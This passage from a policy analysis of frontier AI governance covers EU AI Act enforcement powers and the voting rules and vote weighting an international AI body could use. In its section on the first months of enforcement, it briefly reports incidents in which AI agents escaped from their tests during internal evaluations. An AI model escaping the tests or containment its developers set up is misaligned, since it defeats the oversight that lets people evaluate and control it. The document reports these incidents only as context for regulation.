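If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model or bring in independent experts to do so. Under the Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the evaluators can ask for the source code, the model weights and all the access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging of their tests. This is a sensible precaution, since a developer that knew the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

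*Article 93* allows three kinds of corrective measure:

1. The developer must comply with its basic duties, such as documentation.
2. The developer must reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it.
3. The developer must restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The article calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. None of them explicitly empowers the Commission to stop a training run. The Commission might argue that reducing a risk sometimes requires pausing development, but a court would have to accept that reading.

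*Article 101* caps fines at 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap therefore applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

Basing the cap on the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's turnover rises from €10 billion to €40 billion, its maximum fine in the second year is €300 million, less than three days of sales. If a fifth of those sales are in the EU, losing the European market would cost it €8 billion a year. Restricting sales is a much greater threat than a fine, but the Commission depends on fines to enforce the restriction. Periodic penalty payments could make continued defiance expensive. Article 101 mentions them but sets no rate, so an international charter should specify one.

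### What the member states kept

Each member state has a representative on the AI Board. The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model and, under Article 90, inform the Board when it acts on a warning from the scientific panel, but the Board cannot veto either step. Governments have more control over the rules of procedure because a committee of their representatives votes on those rules.

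National authorities enforce the Act against most other AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They can ask the Commission to investigate a general-purpose model if their own work requires it. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office also oversees systems that a developer builds on its own model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. A chatbot and the model behind it will therefore often have the same regulator.

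Member states also kept their own military and national security AI outside the Commission's supervision. The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to an army and to office workers cannot use the army's contract to escape the civilian rules. The exemption is close to the narrow one that an international charter would need for military AI.

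Finally, the member states can change the law together with the Parliament. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act this way. The Council approved it on 29 June 2026, and it was in the Act's consolidated text by 27 July because EU regulations do not need the national ratification that slows treaty amendments.

The package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The consolidated text shows no changes to the articles on documents, evaluations, corrective measures and fines, so the Commission's main powers over frontier developers seem unchanged.

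### From an alert to a court

Suppose an American company sells a model in the EU, and some members of the AI Act's scientific panel suspect that it helps users to design pathogens. The panel has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appoints for two years. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, at least four fifths must come from the EU or three associated countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. No EU member state or associated country may have more than three experts, so no government could fill the panel with its own nationals.

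A formal alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes. The AI Office must then decide whether to act within two weeks of receiving all the information it asked for. It may close the alert without acting, so the panel cannot force the Commission to take action.

If the AI Office takes up the case, the timetable might look like this:

| Step | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|
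| The AI Office considers the alert | 14 (legal limit) | 14 |
| The company supplies documents | 14 (assumed) | 28 |
| Evaluators test the model | 30 (assumed) | 58 |
| The company answers the preliminary findings | 21 (legal minimum) | 79 |

The company could end the case early by offering commitments to reduce the risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and take no further action. Otherwise, it can request corrective measures after the evaluation without first imposing a fine.

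The 79-day figure is optimistic because it leaves out the time officials need to write their findings and settle any dispute over confidential documents. The Commission issued its first fines under another law, the Digital Markets Act, 13 months after opening the cases. Even 79 days is longer than the seven weeks a leading model typically stays in front, so the company might have moved on to a newer model before the Commission fined it for the old one.

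The July rules allow the Commission to act faster. If the matter is urgent and the Commission has prima facie evidence that the developer broke the Act, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, and these can keep a model off the market. The requirement for evidence of a breach limits their use, because a model could turn out to be dangerous even if its developer had done everything the Act requires.

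Interim measures may also be open to legal challenge. Articles 93 and 101 don't mention them, and the Commission set out this power in a regulation it wrote itself. A company would probably argue that a regulation about procedure cannot create a new power to remove products from the market. The Commission could answer that it already has the power to restrict models and that the regulation only sets the procedure for using it in an emergency. An international body's founding treaty should include its emergency powers, so that the founding states can see what they are agreeing to.

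The company can appeal a Commission fine to the EU's General Court and then, on points of law, to the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Unlike under Euratom, an appeal does not suspend the Commission's decision unless the judges order a suspension. The company's home government has no formal role at any stage.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent two sets of requests. In the first, it asked some of the leading developers how they secure their models, arrange external evaluations and monitor use after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their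 training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but Article 101 contains no such exception for general-purpose models.

The Commission's tone hardened after the incidents in which AI agents escaped from their tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

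The Commission has also begun to build its own expertise. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is preparing secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be especially useful because employees often know about a problem long before it is documented.

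The news site Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. A request for information does not imply wrongdoing. In December Mätzler was still drawing lessons from the August letters. These accounts describe questions and warnings, but no fine or recall. They are evidence that the Commission can make developers answer its letters, but not yet that it can make them withdraw a product.

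Much of the daily supervision relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. The Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code. This saves effort for a small office with much to check, but officials may miss dangers that its drafters did not anticipate.

### Why companies and governments comply

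The Commission can bind American developers because they want to sell in Europe. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission does not need inspectors in California, because a developer would rather hand over its test results than lose access to hundreds of millions of potential customers.

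Member states have other reasons to comply. The Act's first stated purpose is to improve the EU's internal market, and one set of rules for general-purpose models is simpler for business than 27 national ones. National courts already apply EU law, and the Court of Justice can fine a government that defies its judgments. Member states also share a budget and a trade policy. A government would have to risk all of this to escape one AI decision.

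An agency that deals only with frontier AI would have no such hold over its members, because a state could leave after an unwelcome order and lose little except its seat. The EU's example therefore supports attaching an AI agreement to something members would miss, such as a supply of chips. It is much weaker evidence that states would obey a free-standing agency merely because its charter is supranational.

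Most European governments also gave up fairly little by delegating these powers, because they host no frontier developer. France, the home of Mistral, is the main exception. The Commission mostly regulates companies from outside Europe, so European governments gave up less than the United States or China would under a similar arrangement.

The European case still has some value as a precedent, because it shows that large states sometimes accept supranational decisions against their own companies. In 2019 the Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom, although the German and French governments both wanted it. But trains have little bearing on the military balance, and neither government feared that the other would use the decision to gain a strategic advantage.

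### The limits of the Commission's reach

The Commission has authority over the European market, but most frontier training happens elsewhere. If a company trained a dangerous model in Texas, used it only internally and never offered it in Europe, the Act would probably not apply. This gap showed in the case that prompted Regnier's warning, where agents escaped during internal tests and the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

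Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has replied that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her reply has merit, at least for models that a company intends to sell in Europe. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training ends. Developers also tend to sell much the same model everywhere, so a safeguard built for Europe can protect people in other regions. Neither the notification rule nor these safeguards help with a model that its developer does not release.

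Companies can also withhold a product from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its new Llama models, blaming unpredictable regulation. That is acceptable if a model endangers only its users, since Europeans are then safe from it. But if the danger crosses borders, as with a model that breaks into computer systems, Europeans would share the risk without the benefits or any control. A recall would also achieve little once a developer has published the model's weights.

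Pressure from the United States may be a harder problem than the gaps in the law. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Europe needs American chips and models, so recalling a model could hurt European businesses as well as the developer. Help Net Security expected the new powers to add to existing tensions with American companies (*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

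The Commission has nevertheless shown some willingness to act. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Delegation also protects individual governments from outside pressure. If Washington presses an Irish minister to drop a case against an AI developer, the minister can truthfully answer that only the Commission has that power.

The pressure then falls on the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. It could be tempted to go easy on a developer in return for lower tariffs on European cars. An international body would be less exposed to this if its inspectors worked for an agency with no role in trade talks and had to publish their reasons for closing a case.

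## Choosing the decision rule

The European Commission can act against a developer without a vote by governments. Most proposals for an international body would leave at least some decisions to the member states, so the charter must specify how many have to agree. A high threshold lets a few states block action against a real danger, while a low one lets a majority impose a restriction that the evidence does not justify.

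The rules are easiest to compare when applied to the same decision. Suppose a body has 35 members with one vote each and bans training runs above 10^24 operations. New tests suggest that models trained with 3 × 10^23 operations can carry out serious cyberattacks, and the technical staff propose lowering the threshold to 10^23.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Under consensus, a proposal passes if no member objects. Unanimity is slightly stricter because every member has to vote in favour, but the two rules are the same if each member either agrees or objects. If each member independently agrees with probability 0.9, a body of two reaches unanimity with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability falls to about 0.35 for ten members and about 0.025 for 35, so in a body of 35, a proposal that almost every government likes would fail about 39 times out of 40.

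A two-thirds rule in the same body requires 24 votes. If each member has a 0.9 probability of supporting a proposal, it is practically certain to pass. At 0.6, the expected number of supporters is 21, three short of the threshold, and the probability of passing falls to about 0.20. Under a simple majority rule, which requires 18 votes, that probability would be 0.89.

The evidence may also be wrong. The last column below assumes that the models are harmless and that each member, misled by the tests, supports the lower threshold with probability 0.4.

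| Rule | Members needed to block | Real danger, clear evidence (0.9) | Real danger, disputed evidence (0.6) | False alarm (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of 35 | 1 | 0.025 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Council of two, each with a veto | 1 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Two thirds of 35 | 12 | 0.9999 | 0.20 | 0.0006 |
| Simple majority of 35 | 18 | almost 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Consensus prevents unjustified rules mainly because it prevents nearly all new rules. The two-thirds rule rarely leads to restrictions over false alarms, but it misses four out of five real dangers when the evidence is disputed. A simple majority catches most of those dangers and restricts developers needlessly in about one false alarm in nine. The council of two does worse than the simple majority in every column, because mistakes cancel out less across two judgements than across 35.

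The council's advantage is speed. Two governments that agree could change the threshold in an afternoon, whereas 35 delegates have to ask their governments for instructions and then meet. Consensus means waiting for the slowest government to reply, and although a majority can go ahead without the last few replies, it still has to wait for a meeting.

### Why real votes differ from the arithmetic

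Governments tend to be right or wrong together because they read the same technical report and follow their allies. If the 35 members form five blocs of seven that always vote as one, consensus at 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.59 instead of 0.025. The two-thirds rule becomes much less safe, because four blocs are now enough to pass a proposal and the chance of acting on a false alarm rises from 0.0006 to 0.09. Shared errors therefore remove much of the protection that a large membership seems to offer, though a second technical team that examines the evidence separately might restore some of it.

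Members also differ in how likely they are to agree. If 34 governments are certain to support the lower threshold, but the host state of the leading developer has only a 10% chance of supporting it, the proposal has a 10% chance of passing by consensus and is certain to pass under the two-thirds rule.

Bargaining changes the result again, because a member that can block a proposal may agree to it in return for concessions. The host state might ask for money, an exemption for a run that has already started, or a milder limit. Members would then reach consensus far more often than calculated, but possibly on a useless text. If they settle on 5 × 10^23, every government can announce a reduction while the models that caused the alarm remain legal. Under a majority rule, a government that expects to lose has a reason to compromise before the vote, so the possibility of a vote can affect negotiations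 even if none is held.

### Chips whose rules expire

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to build a voting rule into AI chips. Each chip would carry an additional processor that enforces a set of rules, for instance by refusing to train a model above a compute threshold unless it passes certain safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only if they carried the right cryptographic signatures. The basic scheme has three parts:

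1. All approvers, which would probably be a few major states or blocs, must sign any new set of rules.
2. Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months. A chip whose owner has not installed a newer set by then locks down.
3. A smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rules if the full group cannot agree on new ones.

If there were five approvers, all five would have to sign to lower the threshold, but only three would have to sign to keep it. A single approver could therefore block a reduction but could not shut down the world's chips by refusing to sign.

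Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most risk-tolerant approver largely sets the risk level for everyone, because every approver can refuse a new rule. Suppose the current limit is 10^24 and three approvers would prefer 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23. They all want a reduction, but the third can hold out for 8 × 10^23 because it minds the old limit least. Under majority voting, the second approver's preference would probably prevail because it is the middle one. Adding approvers makes it harder to abuse the system for one group's political goals, but also makes it more likely that one of them tolerates a great deal of risk.

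The third approver's advantage depends on the extension procedure. If nobody could extend the old rules, failure to agree would lock the chips, and the state with the most to lose from idle data centres would have to give way. That could well be the state that had resisted the lower limit. Aarne and Petrie recognise that such a system would be unstable and that approvers could use the deadline to extract excessive concessions. They also note the argument that each approver should be able to block the whole industry because developing AI could endanger everyone and so should have the consent of all the major stakeholders.

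Requiring too few or too many signatures to extend the old rules is therefore risky. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to a stricter limit and then secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres. If too many are needed, a few approvers can block an extension to put pressure on the others. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could do this to the third.

A less drastic fallback would help. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline set of rules that still allows small computations and could leave most uses outside research and development unaffected. They expect this to be very hard to build into early versions of the chips, but a treaty could set a similar fallback in a few sentences. For example, if a training threshold lapsed, the treaty could keep existing models in use but delay new large training runs.

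The two researchers also consider requiring *k* of *n* votes to pass new rules, and they explain why major states would still demand a veto. No known mechanism can ensure that the rules are neutral. A majority could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, either because of a political quarrel or to force that country to share its technology. States might accept this risk if they did not know which of them would be outvoted, but the United States and China can guess quite easily that the other members would want to restrain them.

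A treaty has one advantage over chips because it can prohibit rules that single out a state and leave a court to decide which rules do so. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could express such a prohibition precisely enough for a chip to apply it. The prohibition might persuade a medium-sized host to give up its veto, but probably not a superpower.

A drafter should not copy the paper's veto formula, which is one vote too low. Under the formula, a country can block new rules alone if it has *n − k* votes, where *n* is the total number of votes and *k* is the number required to pass a proposal. With 35 votes in total and 24 required, that would be 11, but the other members would still have the 24 votes they need. The country needs 12 votes, or *n − k + 1*.

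### What happens if nobody decides

A deadlock usually leaves the old limit in place, so a rule that makes decisions difficult favours whoever prefers that limit. The drafters can reverse this advantage without changing the number of votes required. For example, the training threshold could fall by a factor of three every January unless 24 of the 35 members vote to keep it. A group of 12 members, which could block a reduction under an ordinary two-thirds vote, could then guarantee one.

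The Montreal Protocol has a fast procedure, called adjustment, for tightening limits on gases it already covers, and the result binds even members that do nothing after the vote. Under the original text, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the parties must first make every effort to reach consensus. As a last resort, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt an adjustment, provided they account for at least half of the total consumption of the controlled substances. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaces the consumption condition with a requirement for majorities among both the developing countries that qualify for special treatment and all other parties, so neither group can outvote the other.

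An adjustment normally takes effect six months after official notice, so the wait after the vote is somewhat longer. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows that one package adopted on 29 June 1990 took effect on 7 March 1991, about 36 weeks later. Another, from November 1992, took effect the following September, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. A later version of the protocol, reproduced by METI, Japan's economy ministry, also requires six months' notice before the meeting. Under that rule, a change like the 1990 one would take about 14 months from proposal to effect. That would be adequate for an annual review of AI thresholds but too slow to address a training run that takes a few weeks.

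In the 1970s, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) reversed the default for many of its rules, so that amendments take effect unless enough governments object. IMO's *Conventions* reports that governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, between 1966 and 1973, but none received the acceptances needed to take effect. Under the 1974 version, amendments to most of the technical annexes take effect after two years unless more than a third of the governments, or governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The committee in charge can shorten the period to one year, and amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

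This procedure, known as tacit acceptance, makes the greatest difference when most governments care little about a proposal. If 14 of 35 members formally accept a lower training threshold, 4 object and 17 never reply, the proposal falls ten votes short under a rule that requires two thirds to accept. Under tacit acceptance it passes, because blocking it would take 12 objections.

### How a majority failed to vote

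A dispute over shipping emissions shows how hard opponents will fight over the default. In April 2025, IMO members approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard and charge ships for excess greenhouse gases. According to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge.

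At the October meeting that was supposed to adopt the framework, some members proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), a shipping association's account, describes the proposal as crucial to what followed. The draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance. Explicit acceptance would have made the start date uncertain and probably much later, if the rules took effect at all.

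The members never voted on that proposal, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. GTR's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed* reports that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Postponing the decision required only a simple majority, but adopting the framework required two thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting. With the same 106 votes cast, adoption would have needed 71 votes, compared with 54 for the delay.

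The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* explains that even if supporters had won the vote, states with more than half of the registered tonnage could have overturned the result through written objections. Supporters therefore worried about winning too narrowly.

In spring 2026, 59 countries backed the IMO's Net-Zero Framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. If those 110 countries had voted on adoption, the supporters would have had a majority but fallen 15 votes short of two thirds. The opponents included Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) notes that several oil-producing states insisted that any framework should be based on consensus. That rule would have given each of them a veto.

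In December the IMO put off the decision again. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that its Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. His concern is reasonable, because governments have to carry out whatever they adopt. But the talks have moved on to a new text, and the rules would now take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. Although the IMO can decide by vote, on this issue it has acted much as if it needed consensus.

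An AI charter could prevent some of this with two clauses. It should specify which acceptance procedure applies to each type of decision, so that nobody can reopen that choice at the decisive meeting. It should also limit adjournments, perhaps to 14 days for a vote on a training threshold. Neither clause would stop a powerful state from threatening the others.

### The same veto with the default reversed

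The UN Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes for a substantive decision, with none of the five permanent members voting against. In practice, abstaining does not block a decision. If each permanent member independently agreed with probability 0.9, all five would agree with probability 0.59. When they do not all agree, the Council usually does not act, so a veto protects a state that has broken the rules.

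The clause that brought back UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 reversed this default. Once a state in the 2015 nuclear agreement complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia and China could use their vetoes only against that resolution, which would not have stopped the sanctions from returning. The voting rule had not changed, but the default now favoured the states that wanted sanctions. The World Trade Organization similarly reverses the default for rulings on trade disputes.

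Reversing the default can settle what the law requires when members disagree, but it cannot make the losing side comply. Russia and China, for example, did not recognise the restored sanctions.

### Which rule for which decision

The best rule depends on how much harm each error would do and how soon the body has to act. The rules below are a reasonable starting point for a body of 35.

| Decision | Rule | If the members cannot agree |
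|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Two thirds | Last year's budget continues, adjusted for inflation |
| Lowering a training threshold beyond the schedule | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds | The scheduled reduction applies |
| Raising a training threshold or stopping a scheduled reduction | Three quarters | The existing schedule applies |
| Emergency pause | Officials order it, and a simple majority can renew it | The pause ends after thirty days |
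| New kind of obligation | Ratification by each state that will be bound | Existing obligations continue |

The default when members fail to agree on a budget is more important than the number of votes needed to pass one. A slightly wrong budget does little harm, but a body without money cannot inspect anything. If last year's budget continues automatically, a government that withholds its agreement can block an increase but cannot close the organisation.

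It should be easier to lower a training threshold than to raise it. Members can later correct a needlessly low threshold that delays useful models, but if a high one allows a dangerous model, nobody can reliably recall every copy of its weights. A three-quarters rule would require 27 votes to raise the threshold, so nine members could prevent it. A two-thirds rule for lowering it is workable, even though such votes often fail when the evidence is disputed, because members would vote only on the larger reductions. The treaty would lower the threshold on a schedule, and officials could make moderate reductions themselves.

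Host states will probably still ask for a veto over these reductions. A possible compromise is to let a reduction adopted by a two-thirds vote last for one year and require the hosts' consent to make it permanent. The hosts might be more willing to lose a vote whose effects expire, and the other members would have a year to collect better evidence.

A vote of 35 governments is too slow to order an emergency pause, so officials have to act first. A simple majority seems right for the first renewal, because members will have had thirty days to examine the evidence and another month's pause would do limited harm. Later renewals should need a two-thirds majority, or a series of narrow votes could turn a temporary order into a permanent ban. Consensus would be a poor rule for renewals because one government could end the pause by withholding its approval, as it can with the thirty-day emergency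 changes in the MIRI draft.

New kinds of obligation, such as restrictions on AI research in a treaty that previously covered only training runs, should require ratification. Tacit acceptance is faster, but a government that acquires a new duty by missing a deadline to object is unlikely to take it seriously. The Montreal Protocol similarly requires ratification for amendments that add new substances. An AI charter should also delay any new obligation until the main host states have ratified it. This in effect gives the hosts a veto, but restrictions on research would achieve very little without them.

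## Weighting votes among states of unequal size

In a body of 35 members with one vote each, a two-thirds rule would let 24 governments lower the training threshold even if none of them had a large data centre. The United States and China could both be outvoted, though they would have to do most of the enforcement. One remedy is to give some states more votes than others. But a state's share of the votes can differ greatly from its voting power, which is how often its vote changes the result. Drafters therefore need to check both.

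### What the votes could depend on

The most obvious candidates are equality, population, economic output, financial contributions and computing capacity. They produce very different results for the two main host states:

| Basis for the votes | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each among 191 members | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| Economic output | 26% | 18% | 56% |
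| Financial contributions (votes in the International Monetary Fund) | 16.5% | 6.1% | 77.4% |
| Computing capacity | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The last row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which estimates each country's share of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in March 2025.

Equal votes favour small states. Weighting votes by population favours China and India, while weighting by economic output favours the United States, China and the large European economies. Weighting by financial contributions favours states that are willing to pay, and can encourage them to contribute more. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) cites a model by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries contribute more money if doing so gives them more control.

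Weighting votes by computing capacity would best reflect which states can carry out a decision about frontier AI, but it would give the most votes to the states that build the most data centres, which are the states the body is meant to restrain. Capacity is also hard to measure. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, China's share of capacity rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% in early 2022 before falling to 15%, though gaps in the data may explain part of the rise. The figures also assign each machine to the country where it is located, though its owner or users may be elsewhere. A charter would have to specify whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts toward the American vote or the Malaysian one.

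### Measuring voting power

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures voting power in three steps:

1. List every coalition of members with enough votes to win.
2. For each member, count the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left. The member is "critical" in those coalitions.
3. Divide each member's count by the total for all members.

Suppose a body's four members are the United States (U), China (C) and two groups of other states (X and Y), each of which votes as one. They have 75, 15, 5 and 5 votes respectively, which is close to their shares of computing power. The quota is the number of votes needed to pass a proposal.

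With a quota of 85, five coalitions win: UC, UCX, UCY, UXY and UCXY. The United States is critical in all five. China is critical in UC, UCX and UCY, but not in UCXY, because the other three still have 85 votes. X and Y are each critical only in UXY. The number of critical positions is 5 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 10, so the index is 0.5 for the United States, 0.3 for China and 0.1 for each group.

| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | U | C | X | Y |
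|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | U alone, UC, UX, UY, UCX, UCY, UXY, UCXY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | UC, UX, UY, UCX, UCY, UXY, UCXY | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 85 | UC, UCX, UCY, UXY, UCXY | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 90 | UC, UCX, UCY, UCXY | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90, and three of the four members | UCX, UCY, UCXY | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The votes are the same in every row, yet China's power ranges from nothing to half. Raising the quota from 85 to 90 increases China's power and leaves X and Y with none, because a proposal then passes if and only if the United States and China both support it. Requiring a third member gives X and Y some power again. A quota of 95 would have exactly the same effect without the extra condition, since the United States and China have only 90 votes between them.

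Changing the weights can have just as large an effect. If 10 votes moved from the United States to China and the quota stayed at 80, China's power would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and X and Y would lose all of theirs while keeping their 5 votes each. A small state that negotiates a fixed share of the votes may therefore still have no influence. Luxembourg had none in the early years of what is now the Council of the European Union. The other five members had 4 or 2 votes each and a decision needed 12 of the 17, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

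### What the index leaves out

The index divides the available power among members but does not measure how often the body can act. The example has 16 possible coalitions, including the empty one. Eight win under a simple majority, but only three win under the strictest rule. The American share of power falls from 1 to 0.375 as the rules get stricter, but the United States can block any proposal in all five cases.

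The same problem appears in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Its Board of Governors, on which all 191 member countries have a seat, takes most decisions by simple majority and some important ones by 85% of the votes. Petróczy calculated that the United States, with 16.49% of the votes, has 23.26% of the power under a simple majority but only 2.91% under the 85% rule, the same as Japan, which has 6.14% of the votes.

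The United States has more power than Japan, even though their index scores are similar. The index treats every coalition as equally likely, and hardly any random coalition of 191 countries reaches 85% of the vote. Most of those that do only just reach it, so losing Japan would usually defeat them too. In practice, countries bargain until nearly everyone agrees, and the United States can block a proposal that all the others support, which Japan cannot do. Drafters should therefore calculate the index and separately list the members that can block a decision alone.

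The index is more informative at lower quotas. Petróczy finds that power in the IMF would match votes most closely at a quota of 58% or 60%, depending on how one measures the difference. At 58%, the United States would have 16.94% of the power. However, only about 26% of possible coalitions could pass a proposal at that quota, compared with about half at 50%.

### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946 the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose argued that weighting votes in proportion to population favours citizens of large countries, though it seems to treat all citizens equally. Suppose each citizen votes yes or no as if by tossing a coin, and the country's delegate to the international body follows the majority. One citizen's vote changes the delegate's vote only if the other citizens are tied. In a country of *N* people, the chance of this is about √(2/(π*N*)), or roughly 1 in 1,250 for a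 population of one million and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million.

If one country has a hundred times as many people as another, a voter in the larger country is ten times less likely to be decisive. For the two countries' voters to have equal influence, the larger country's delegate needs only ten times as much power. A country's voting power should therefore be proportional to the square root of its population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would have about twice the power.

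The square-root rule applies to voting power rather than to votes, so a body that allocates votes by the square root of population also needs a quota at which each state's power is roughly proportional to its votes.

The coin-tossing assumption is weak because citizens of a country watch the same news and follow the same leaders, so their opinions tend to move together. If a national vote is about equally likely to end anywhere between 40% and 60% in favour, the chance of an exact tie is inversely proportional to the population, not to its square root. The same argument would then support weights proportional to population. The rule also assumes that delegates do what most of their citizens want, which is doubtful for democracies on a subject as technical as training thresholds and false for many dictatorships.

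Poland campaigned unsuccessfully for weighting votes by the square root of population when EU governments were negotiating their present voting system in 2007. For an AI body, this rule is a reasonable compromise between equal votes and votes proportional to population, but the mathematics does not show that it is the only fair rule.

### Two majorities at once

A double majority combines two ways of counting, so neither many small states nor a few large ones can pass a decision alone. In the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on EU laws, a proposal needs 55% of the member states, or 15 of 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation this way, according to its *Qualified majority*. The treaty text on EUR-Lex raises the required share of states to 72%, or 20 of 27, in some cases where the proposal does not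 come from the Commission.

Another rule prevents a few large states from blocking the majority. A blocking coalition needs at least four states as well as 35% of the population (Poptcheva and Devaney, 2014). Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half the EU's population but still need a fourth state to block a proposal.

The EU's rule works because its largest member, Germany, has less than a fifth of the population. If votes were based on computing capacity, the United States would have three quarters of them. Any weighted threshold above 25% would give it a veto, while requiring four states to block a decision would remove that veto. An AI charter that copied the EU's rule would therefore need less unequal weights.

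The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which finances environmental projects in developing countries, counts both countries and contributions in formal votes. When it began in the early 1990s, it used the World Bank's system, in which votes depended on shareholdings. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 February 2024* (2024) reports that members replaced this system in 1994 after developing countries called for more democratic decision-making. To pass a formal vote, a proposal now needs the support of 60% of participating countries and of countries that have provided 60% of the contributions, so neither donors nor recipients can spend the money without the other group's agreement.

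The GEF's 32-seat Council has 14 members from developed countries, 16 from developing countries and 2 from countries moving to market economies, according to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*. The Council normally decides by consensus, according to BES-Net's *69th GEF Council meeting* (2025).

Financial contributions justify votes less strongly in an AI body than in the Global Environment Facility. A donor can withhold money from an environmental project, but a state that pays for AI inspections gains no control over the data centres inspected. Contributions are therefore a poor basis for votes on training thresholds, though they suit votes on the budget.

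### Weights that cannot keep up

The United States can veto the IMF's most important decisions because they require 85% of the votes. Members raised the threshold for many such decisions from 80% to 85% in 1978, when the American share had fallen close to one fifth. Without the higher threshold, the United States would have lost its veto as its share fell further. Petróczy cites a study by Dreyer and Schotter of the changes made at that time, which found that 38 countries lost votes but gained voting power as measured by the Banzhaf index.

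China, by contrast, has only 6.08% of the IMF's votes, although its share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026). The Business Times' *China's funding of development institutions up sharply* reports that its share of the World Bank is less than half what it would be under the bank's own formula.

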